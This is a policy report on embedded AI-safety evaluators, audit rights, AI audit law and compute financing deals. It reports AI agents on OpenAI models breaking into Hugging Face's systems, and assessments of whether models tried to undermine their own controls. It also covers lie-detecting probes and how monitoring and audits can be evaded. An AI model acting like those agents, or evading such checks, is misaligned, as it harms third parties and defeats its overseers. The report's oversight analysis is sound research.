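OpenAI controls the proof of claims about its own conduct, so it could attest to the flattering ones and refuse the rest. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal deters this only if readers can tell what kind of claim OpenAI refused to confirm. Readers would learn little from "OpenAI declined one attestation," but "OpenAI declined to confirm how its staff handled monitoring warnings" would raise a question the company might prefer to answer. A contract could require OpenAI to respond by a deadline and let Apollo publish the subject of each refusal.

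The rule also matters less if Apollo never hears the remark. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak with, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If someone not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a concern therefore can't raise it privately with Apollo unless OpenAI has already approved her as a contact. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak with others and have a process for getting company statements on what they learn informally.

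Anthropic's approach is closer to the private interviews that METR proposed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. This encouragement at least doesn't identify everyone who comes forward, though it isn't a contractual right to a private conversation.

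### Leaving early and delivering late

Companies can also share much of their internal information without embedding an evaluator, as those taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, did. Each company gave METR non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally, and access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

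Until that point, each company could read METR's private assessment and then withdraw silently, which protected the companies well. METR risked doing the work and having nothing to publish about a company, not even the fact that it had left. Readers therefore couldn't know whether the report covered every company that had taken part or only those content with what METR had written. METR may have needed to offer this right to get any companies to join a pilot. The agreements of October and November make a silent exit harder, because both companies have named their evaluators and people now expect the reports.

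A developer that stays in the arrangement can still affect the findings by delivering evidence late or incompletely. This happened after agents powered by OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher investigated at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reported that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

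OpenAI may simply have struggled to collect the records, since its own investigation was still under way and its understanding kept changing. Either way, the investigators had the least time to study the fullest evidence, and they could ask only about gaps they noticed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the volume of material led them to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An agreement could reduce the problem by listing the records due at the start and, as with a late checkpoint, starting the review period only when they have all arrived.

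OpenAI also had an advantage at the end, because it could respond to the investigators' report before publication and they could not do the same with OpenAI's. OpenAI redacted non-public information and gave further feedback, after which the investigators made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. OpenAI's own report was partly informed by theirs, but METR had not seen it before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of the investigation (METR, 2026).

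The investigators also said that their choices in drafting, editing and redacting were partly shaped by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. No clause required them to consider this risk. METR had already acknowledged that the same concern about future access affected its decisions about which redactions to resist.

### How independent is an evaluator the company chose?

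Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that without standards, companies could control the access evaluators depend on, which gives them leverage over what evaluators report. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators, so an organisation can lose work even if no one censors it.

Refusing payment removes some of this dependence. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, and METR relies on donations. But METR uses company-supplied tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to NDTV, so it could still lose that support. The Forum's letter would permit such support, since it rules out payment only if it is contingent on findings. The letter also rules out ownership by a developer and other significant commercial business with one. Under Anthropic's similar criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in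 the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

The agreements meet some of the letter's other conditions better than others. Both companies have engaged several evaluators, as the signatories wanted. METR's access at Anthropic is the closest to what the letter calls for, but it excludes model architecture. That exclusion goes beyond the letter's exception for third parties' data, unless Anthropic's own risk assessors can't see the architecture either. The first tier falls short on editorial control. At OpenAI, Transluce has editorial control but says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed. In October, METR had said that such work would ideally include access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, including training code.

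The AI Evaluator Forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot, which should help readers compare the pilot with other evaluations. But adopting the standard doesn't guarantee strong terms. The Forum lists the *Frontier Risk Report* as an early use of AEF-1, and companies could leave that exercise without anyone knowing.

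Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which announced the pilot, called it essential that OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the work's limits. Apollo has since used that freedom to criticize its own agreement. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, published on 4 December, quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety research group, doubt that Apollo can reach a definitive result.

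Records from part of one model's training may be enough for Apollo to check whether that training rewarded bad behaviour. But Apollo also agreed to assess whether models have tried, during internal use, to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and training records from one model can't establish that. OpenAI described the assessment as having two stages and listed the access it would give for the first, so broader access may follow. If it doesn't, Apollo's report should leave the claim about internal use open, and OpenAI should not cite the report to support it.

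Other critics focus on what staff can tell evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Slack would also expose confidential business and personal matters unrelated to safety, so a company could reasonably resist opening all of it. Evaluators could instead search only agreed channels. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company fired him, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. He knows the arrangements well, but he is in dispute with his former employer. Mother Jones, which makes many of the same criticisms, discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

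Anthropic's programme has drawn fewer objections to its terms, but Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes a security specialist, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who thinks it is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says. Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place permanently in large banks, but Krell points out that those examiners work in whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. The six evaluators also receive as many documents as employees do, and have to read them while designing their own tests. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security hopes the arrangement becomes standard.

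OpenAI mainly replies that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. It also says it is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what it shares, which includes source code, training data and monitoring systems, although each assessor receives only what its evaluation needs. It is true that companies and evaluators have not agreed on a standard, but the Forum's letter and METR's proposal were both public before OpenAI announced its terms, so it had examples to follow.

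The promise to deepen access is more persuasive, because a leak can't be undone and so it makes sense to start small. It is also fairly easy to check whether the promise has been kept. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

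## What do audit rights add, and when can they be used?

Embedded evaluators enter a company by invitation, for an agreed period. An audit right is a standing power to inspect records, systems or conduct, and its holder can use it during the deal without a new invitation. The holder may be a customer, a licensor or a public authority.

Suppose a hospital tries a model for summarising patient notes through an API for a month, likes the results and signs a three-year contract. In the contract, the developer promises to delete the notes after 30 days and never train on them. The trial showed how well the model summarises, but not whether the developer would keep its promise, because it had not yet had a chance to break it. Someone has to look at the developer's records in the second or third year to check that.

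If the trial had gone badly, the hospital would have walked away having lost a month. By the time of an audit, it has paid, rebuilt its software around the model and handed over the notes, so leaving is expensive. An audit is therefore useful mainly if the contract provides a remedy for a bad result, such as a refund, a lower price or a right to leave without penalty. Otherwise, a hospital that learns the developer broke its promise still has to sue.

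### What an audit clause has to settle

Developers' negotiated contracts with large customers are mostly private, but Illinois has published detailed audit terms in a statute its governor signed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, and that Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit every year. The table compares the rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* with weaker terms that would be of little use to an auditor. The rules come from the Senate's engrossed version of the bill, so the signed law may differ in places.

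| Term | Illinois rule | A weak term that would empty the right |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The audit happens every year, whether or not anyone suspects a breach | The client may audit only after proving a breach, which it needs the audit to prove |
| Notice | No rule; the developer hires the auditor, so it knows when the audit is coming | The auditor must name the records it wants 90 days ahead, which leaves time to tidy them |
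| Frequency | Once a year | One audit in a three-year contract, so the developer can relax afterwards |
| Scope | Compliance with the Act's safety duties, with access to all materials "reasonably necessary" | Only the documents the developer selects |
| Choice of auditor | The developer chooses a competent auditor; neither may have a financial interest in the other | Any auditor both sides accept, with no deadline for accepting one |
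| Confidentiality | The developer may restrict copying and note-taking and require on-site reading | The auditor may not tell its own client what it found |
| Cost | The developer may pay the auditor, but not according to the result | The client pays for everything, including the developer's staff time at rates the developer sets |
| Consequence | A public report with redactions, and possible civil penalties | The parties "discuss" the findings |

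The weakest term in Illinois's law is probably the scope of the audit. The developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds for deciding when a model is dangerous. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which largely means checking whether it did what it had promised. The framework must cover ten topics, including the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally, but a developer that promises little on each topic will find the audit easier to pass than one that promises a lot.

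A clause can also cover too few systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from more than two dozen organisations, points out that a developer runs many models at once, including internal research models, partner previews and versions adapted for particular customers. An auditor may correctly find that the main product is well controlled but miss a riskier system elsewhere. The hospital would have a similar problem if its clause covered only "the service" and the developer kept a second copy of the notes in a database for its own engineers.

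The investigation of the Hugging Face breach also had a narrow scope. The investigators worked from seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The breach also shows how a trigger can fail. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but its definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it did not oblige OpenAI to report the breach. A commercial clause that allows an audit after a "material security incident" could lead to a similar dispute over whether an incident qualifies.

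Illinois's confidentiality rule protects real secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to write a report describing its methods and the information it reviewed. A contract could instead let auditors take notes that stay on the premises until the report is final.

The rule on payment also has a gap, because an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on this year's result may still want the developer to hire it again next year. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. For the most demanding audits, they want someone other than the audited company to pay.

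### Customers and licensees

Customers of AI developers often have audit rights over personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data for a client must allow and contribute to audits, including inspections, by the client or an auditor the client appoints. The right is hard to use as written because a developer with thousands of business customers can't let each of them into its systems, where an inspector for one might see the data of another.

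One solution is for a single auditor to inspect once and report to all customers. This is cheaper for everybody, but the developer chooses the auditor and the scope, and the hospital may get a summary that doesn't mention deletion. The hospital could accept the shared report and keep the right to its own audit if the report is more than a year old, leaves out a promise the hospital cares about, or describes a failure.

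A developer has less need to audit API customers, because their requests pass through its own machines. If a customer runs the model on its own hardware, the customer keeps the logs, and the developer depends on an audit right to learn how many people use the model and for what. If a licensee pays for 1,000 users and an audit finds 1,400, the contract can require it to pay for the other 400 with interest, and to pay for the audit if the shortfall exceeds, say, 5%. These payments leave the developer about where it would have been if the licensee had paid for all 1,400 users on time.

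Audits do much less to protect the weights, because an auditor is unlikely to find an extra copy. Limits on how a customer uses a model are also hard to police, especially for a military customer like the Pentagon, because the records that would reveal a breach may be classified.

### How much assurance an audit can give

"Audit" can mean anything from two weeks of API tests to permanent monitoring. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions, whether or not they favor the company. An AAL covers the company's practices as well as its models, unlike the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed for tests of dangerous capabilities.

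| Level | Length | Access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with visible reasoning and filters the auditor can switch off; written statements from the company | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; interviews across several teams | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
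| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; several independent teams; short-notice inspections | Evasion techniques nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

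At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, it draws its conclusions mainly from evidence it has gathered itself, for example by repeating some of the company's tests, but still assumes the company isn't actively deceiving it. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor plans for deception, and AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough to verify a treaty between countries.

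Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are loose. METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic, which included about fifteen interviews, resembles AAL-2 in its length and methods. METR's ten-day API test of Claude Opus 5.5 was shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit.

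Naming a level in the contract is clearer than requiring "an independent audit", but the contract also needs an expiry rule. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. They suggest reviewing things that change slowly, such as governance, every six or twelve months, with a new review after each release or serious incident. For things that change daily, such as the behaviour of an API, they suggest automated monitoring.

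### Can more data replace deeper access?

Developers resist giving auditors deep access to their models, so auditors would like to know whether other resources can substitute for it. Goyal and colleagues studied this in a simulation, training small neural networks called probes to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model a probe could see, how many queries it could make, and how many parameters it had, which was a proxy for computing power. They ran each combination 64 times on three tasks.

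The first task was to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people, a common measure of unfairness. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers as audit targets. For reasonably large probes, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while showing the probe more of the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

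The results were very different for detecting manipulation, where the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to another input, chosen to look plausible. A probe given only the final yes-or-no prediction did no better than guessing, however many queries or parameters it had. It improved when given the model's raw score and internal layers. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but a larger probe rarely helped.

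In the third task, probes had to recognise lies told by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The score is the chance that a probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without access to the internal layers, a probe trained on 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90. With access to one layer, a probe trained on 100 transcripts scored 0.92, and one trained on 3,000 scored 0.98. Further layers added almost nothing on average. But with the most data and full access, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when the probes were tested on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, and extra training data sometimes made this worse.

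A developer that won't open its model's internals could therefore offer more queries to an auditor checking for fairness. Extra queries would be almost no use to an auditor who suspects the developer of doctoring the answers. The exact numbers shouldn't go into a contract, though, because two of the tasks used small artificial classifiers, and the lie detectors were trained on a benchmark with known lies, which a real auditor may not have. The probes' sizes also don't translate into a computing budget, and a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources.

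### What 299 records can show

An auditor of the hospital's contract has to check records, and usually can't read them all. Suppose the developer kept 1% of the notes past the 30-day limit. One randomly chosen record is clean with probability 0.99, so *n* records are all clean with probability 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach, the auditor needs that probability to be at most 5%:

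0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The auditor needs a random sample of 299 records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one breach if 1% of records contain one. A sample of 100 would give only a 63% chance. The number needed is practically the same for 100,000 records as for 100 million, so auditing a much larger set takes little extra work. If only 0.1% of records contain a breach, the auditor needs 2,995. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every breach it reads. If it recognises only half, it needs 598 records instead of 299.

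A clean sample doesn't prove there were no breaches. If the developer kept 0.5% of the notes too long, a sample of 299 notes would still be clean about 22% of the time. With a million notes in total, the auditor would then miss 5,000 breaches.

These figures hold only if every record has the same chance of selection. Suppose the hospital sent 100,000 notes and the developer kept 1,000 of them too long. If the developer leaves 900 of those out of the list it gives the auditor, the rate in the list falls to about 0.1%, and the chance of finding a breach by checking 299 records falls from 95% to about 26%. If it leaves out all 1,000, the auditor could read every record on the list without finding a breach.

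The choice of records can mislead an auditor even when everyone is honest. If all the breaches happened in one week, and the developer supplies every record from four randomly chosen weeks of the year, the auditor has a 92% chance of missing them. It would have read thousands of records and learned less than from 299 chosen across the whole year.

The auditor should therefore draw the sample itself, from a list it can check against a source the developer doesn't control. The hospital knows that it sent 100,000 notes, so a list of 99,000 would be visibly incomplete. Most audits have no such total. An auditor looking for undisclosed training runs might instead compare the company's records of computing use with its declared projects. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as one safeguard against selective disclosure, and also suggest protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers. If a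 company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards already allow. A contract can do the same by treating missing records as breaches until the developer proves otherwise.

### Powers that don't depend on a contract

The law requires or allows some inspections even if the parties have not agreed to them. The table shows the legal position in late 2026.

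| Source | Who may inspect | When | What can follow | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | When documents leave compliance unclear, or to investigate systemic risk | Fines; urgent measures, including keeping a model off the market | In force, with detailed rules since 10 August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | Every year | A published report; penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Signed; audits required from 2028 |
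| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors that meet state criteria, if a developer hires one | When the developer chooses | The audit counts as evidence in court but doesn't settle the case | Signed; SB 813 criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | Proposed |
| White House Accord | An outside auditor | Depends on the companies | No legal penalty | Signed; voluntary |

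The European Commission's powers are the strongest of these, because it can demand access without the developer's consent. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, a request for access must state its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office doesn't have to wait for a release or an incident, but it must consult the board of member states' representatives before requesting access.

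The Act mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that access may extend to weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August 2026 as the date the regulation entered into force.

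The rule on access doesn't settle whether officials could take a copy of the weights or would have to examine them on the developer's servers. Each decision requesting access sets its own conditions, so a developer that receives one should first check which it requires. Inspecting the weights on the developer's servers gives evaluators most of what they need, and a copy outside the company would increase the risk of theft.

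The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record the Commission's tests. This stops the developer from learning the tests and training a model to pass them, but it also removes evidence that would help trace a leak. In return, the appointed experts must maintain security protocols and keep what they see confidential. The developer can submit reasoned objections to an expert's independence but cannot veto the appointment.

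The Future of Life Institute objected in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (Uuk, 2026) that the March draft didn't require experts to declare conflicts of interest, and asked for a way to remove experts whose independence was in doubt. The final regulation includes both. Uuk also wanted the length of an evaluation to match the model's complexity and risk, but the regulation still doesn't specify a length, so the Commission can give its experts as little time as some private evaluators have had.

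If an evaluation goes badly, the Commission can open proceedings that may end in a fine, and the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. Before opening proceedings, the Commission can order urgent measures if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement. It can also reopen a closed case, for instance if it relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. A private audit clause could copy this reopening rule, so that a developer couldn't rely on a clean result obtained by withholding records.

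Illinois leaves more to the developer. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and must describe the kind of information it removed and why.

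Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. The maximum penalty for a first violation is at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue and about what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost, so the first fine for skipping an audit might be no more than the price of the audit. Later violations cost up to $3 million each, and a company would have to explain to customers why it had no report. Customers can strengthen the deterrent by making a published finding of material non-compliance a ground for ending their contracts.

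California has regulated AI auditors but hasn't required any audits. The law signed on 9 September, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organisations" and procedures for suspending them. A separate law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, as CIO Dive reports. The software industry group BSA called SB 813 premature, partly because California had no general requirement for private-sector AI audits. The objection is fair, but other states and private contracts can require an auditor from California's registry, and a recognised registry would remove one common excuse for delay, that the two sides can't agree on who is qualified.

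At federal level, Goyal and colleagues cite the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits of frontier AI companies. It was introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 and was still a proposal when they wrote on 25 November. Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce the accord, so a company that skipped its audit would risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure, but not a fine.

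Under the engrossed text, a developer can comply with the Illinois law by following a federal one, if the federal one requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. The FRONTIER Act, still a bill, might one day qualify. The accord requires nothing, so it can't replace the Illinois audit.

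## How do compute deals tie money and shares to delivery?

Computing capacity is easier to inspect than a company's conduct, because an inspector can count chips and read an electricity meter. But both sides have to commit billions of dollars years before there is anything to inspect. The supplier buys land, power equipment and chips before it is paid most of the price. The developer plans its next training runs around machines that haven't been built, and may not find replacements if they arrive late.

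Contracts and announcements usually measure this capacity by the electrical power the equipment draws, in gigawatts. Chips change every year, so a contract that runs to 2030 can't easily specify which ones it will cover. Five contract terms divide most of the risk between the parties.

| Term | What it means | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Gigawatt commitment | A promise to buy or supply a stated amount of capacity | Both: the supplier can order parts, and the developer can plan |
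| Prepayment | Part of the price, due before the capacity opens and usually credited against later bills | The supplier |
| Take-or-pay | The customer pays for a minimum amount whether or not it uses it | The supplier |
| Acceptance test | The equipment has to pass an agreed test before regular payments start | The customer |
| Delay remedy | A fee credit, a fixed sum per day or a right to cancel if the capacity opens late | The customer |

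Suppose a cloud company agrees to supply 100 megawatts of computing capacity for five years at $1.2 billion a year, and spends $4 billion to build and equip the site. The customer prepays 20% of the $6 billion total, so the cloud company has $2.8 billion of its own or borrowed money at stake on opening day. If it credits the prepayment evenly against the bills, it collects $960 million a year and recovers the $2.8 billion in almost three years, ignoring interest and running costs. If the customer left after two years, the cloud company would be $880 million short and have two-year-old chips to rent out. A take-or-pay clause would make the customer pay for the remaining years even if it stopped using the capacity.

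Until the site opens, the customer has $1.2 billion at stake. The contract might give it a credit of $1 million for each day of delay, up to $120 million. If the site opens 180 days late, the customer gets only $120 million, which may be small compared with the cost of releasing a model half a year late. A right to cancel and recover the prepayment offers more protection if the cloud company can repay it. But the company has probably spent the money on the unfinished site, so the customer also needs a bank guarantee or a claim on the equipment.

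### AMD's warrant for OpenAI

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, used its own shares to encourage OpenAI to keep buying its chips. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, includes most of the text of a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. The warrant lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, in tranches that depend on its purchases of up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips.

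Shares "vest" once the purchase and price conditions are met, but OpenAI can't buy any of them until it also meets the technical and commercial conditions.

| Condition | What AMD has disclosed | What would prove it | What remains secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | The first tranche vests after delivery of one gigawatt of MI450-series chips, and the whole warrant after purchases of six | Invoices and shipping records | Tranche sizes; who confirms the count |
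| AMD's share price | Targets rise to $600 for the final tranche, alongside separate "stock performance thresholds" | Nasdaq prices | The other targets; whether one day's closing price is enough |
| Technical and commercial conditions | OpenAI has to fulfil them before it can buy the vested shares | Depends on the condition | What they are; who judges them |
| Deadline | 5 October 2030 | The calendar | Nothing |

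AMD redacted the vesting schedule and the exercise conditions, so the public can't tell who decides whether a milestone has been reached. When OpenAI exercises the warrant, AMD must calculate the shares' market value in good faith by averaging the Nasdaq price over the previous five trading days. It's unclear whether the price targets use the same average.

Billions of dollars could depend on whether AMD's shares need to close above $600 only once or must be above $600 when the sixth gigawatt arrives. finanzen.at's *AMD Has Promised OpenAI and Meta Up to 320 Million Shares* (2026) reports that AMD first closed above $600 on 21 September 2026, so if one close is enough, AMD has already reached the hardest price target. If the price must be above $600 when the sixth gigawatt arrives, the target is still open. Realtid's *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* put the price at around $540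 in early November.

The purchase condition also varies between documents. The filing refers to "delivery" of the first gigawatt, while AMD's press release refers to its "deployment". Chips in a warehouse satisfy only the first. The matching warrant that AMD gave Meta in February 2026 uses "shipment" as the trigger, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026). It also counts chips bought through third parties only if they are for Meta's sole benefit. AMD's summary of the OpenAI warrant has no such limit, though the redacted schedule might.

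OpenAI is bound to buy only the first gigawatt. The filing describes buying the other five as a condition of receiving more shares, and mentions no promise to buy them. If OpenAI stops after one gigawatt, AMD may have no claim for the lost sales, but it keeps the remaining shares.

OpenAI pays for the chips before it gets the shares, so it depends on AMD to honour the warrant later. AMD reduced that risk by issuing the warrant when the two companies signed the deal. AMD must also keep enough shares in reserve and may not use a reorganisation to avoid its obligations. If AMD ends the supply agreement because OpenAI breached it, OpenAI still receives the shares it was already entitled to buy but loses the rest.

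### One tranche in numbers

Suppose the first tranche is 25 million shares, a little less than a sixth of the total, with a price target of $250. Both figures are invented because the real ones are secret.

1. AMD delivers 0.9 gigawatts and OpenAI pays for them. Nothing vests, unless the schedule allows partial credit.
2. AMD delivers the last 0.1 gigawatts. AMD's shares trade at $540, so the price target is also met and the 25 million shares vest.
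3. OpenAI meets the technical and commercial conditions and can now exercise the warrant.
4. OpenAI pays $250,000 and receives shares worth $13.5 billion. It could instead give up 463 of the shares and pay no cash.

AMD normally has to issue the shares within five business days, or after any antitrust approval. OpenAI can then sell them, subject to some limits, and use the money to pay for the next gigawatt.

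The tranche could be worth more than the chips OpenAI must buy to earn it. Meta agreed to buy up to $60 billion of AMD's chips over five years, according to Business Standard's *AMD's OpenAI, Meta chip deals trigger $1 billion quarterly charge*. If that covers all six of Meta's gigawatts, each gigawatt costs about $10 billion. OpenAI's price isn't public, but at the same rate it would pay about $10 billion for one gigawatt and receive $13.5 billion in shares.

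AMD probably did not plan a discount that large. Its shares traded near $165 when it announced the deal, so 25 million shares were worth $4.1 billion. Because AMD promised a number of shares rather than a sum of money, the discount grew as the price rose. AMD's other shareholders have little reason to complain if the OpenAI deal caused the rise. At $600 they would have gained about $435 on each of some 1.64 billion shares, or more than $700 billion, while OpenAI's whole warrant would be worth $96 billion. But demand for AI chips rose everywhere in that period, so part of OpenAI's reward comes from a boom that its purchases from AMD did not cause.

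杨 (2026), in *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量*, reports that AMD started volume shipments of its MI455X chip in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI was among the customers already running workloads on the first Helios racks, which hold 72 of these chips each. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expected deployments to rise sharply in the fourth quarter.

AMD recorded a charge of about $1.1 billion for the OpenAI and Meta warrants in the third quarter. It will revalue them every quarter, based mainly on its share price. Its finance chief, Jean Hu, said the warrants would start to dilute other shareholders only when the customers met the conditions, and that AMD would give more guidance on the timing in 2027. AMD has announced no change to the terms.

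AMD's filing gives the same $600 share-price target for the final tranche of Meta's warrant. This contradicts a Reuters report, carried by Business Standard, that the warrant has no share-price thresholds.

### Nvidia's gigawatts and Amazon's $35 billion

In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent with OpenAI to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of its systems, and announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed" (NVIDIA, 2025). The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026. Outlook Business' *Nvidia-OpenAI $100Bn Partnership* describes an initial $10 billion, with later tranches released as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt.

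Under AMD's warrant, OpenAI has to raise the cash for each gigawatt and gets a discount afterwards in AMD shares. Nvidia would have supplied cash, so OpenAI could have used the tranche for one gigawatt to help pay for the next. In return, Nvidia would have owned part of OpenAI, which would have exposed it to the success of OpenAI's business as well as to OpenAI's orders.

Nvidia and OpenAI's letter of intent never became a contract, so Nvidia never owed an instalment for a deployed gigawatt. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in December 2025 that the partnership was still at the letter-of-intent stage, as Roytburg (2025) reported. In February 2026 the companies replaced the framework with a $30 billion equity investment, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026).

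Nvidia's replacement investment was part of a funding round with Amazon and SoftBank. According to CNA's *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*, The Information reported during negotiations that Nvidia and SoftBank would each pay in three instalments over the year. If the final terms were the same, OpenAI received the money on set dates, whether or not it had deployed any chips. Such a schedule is simpler to administer, but under it Nvidia could no longer withhold money if the data centres fell behind.

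In February 2026, Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion, initially with $15 billion upfront and $35 billion to follow if certain conditions were met. OpenAI agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and to add $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI*. The reported conditions for the $35 billion were a stock-market listing or an "AGI milestone", and did not depend on how much capacity Amazon delivered or OpenAI used.

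Amazon disclosed in its quarterly filing of 31 July that it had invested the full $50 billion in OpenAI, according to *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资* (新浪网, 2026). *Amazon полностью закрыла сделку с OpenAI на $50 млрд* (Darth Sahara, 2026) describes the last $35 billion as ahead of schedule. Amazon now owns about 5% of OpenAI, according to *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026).

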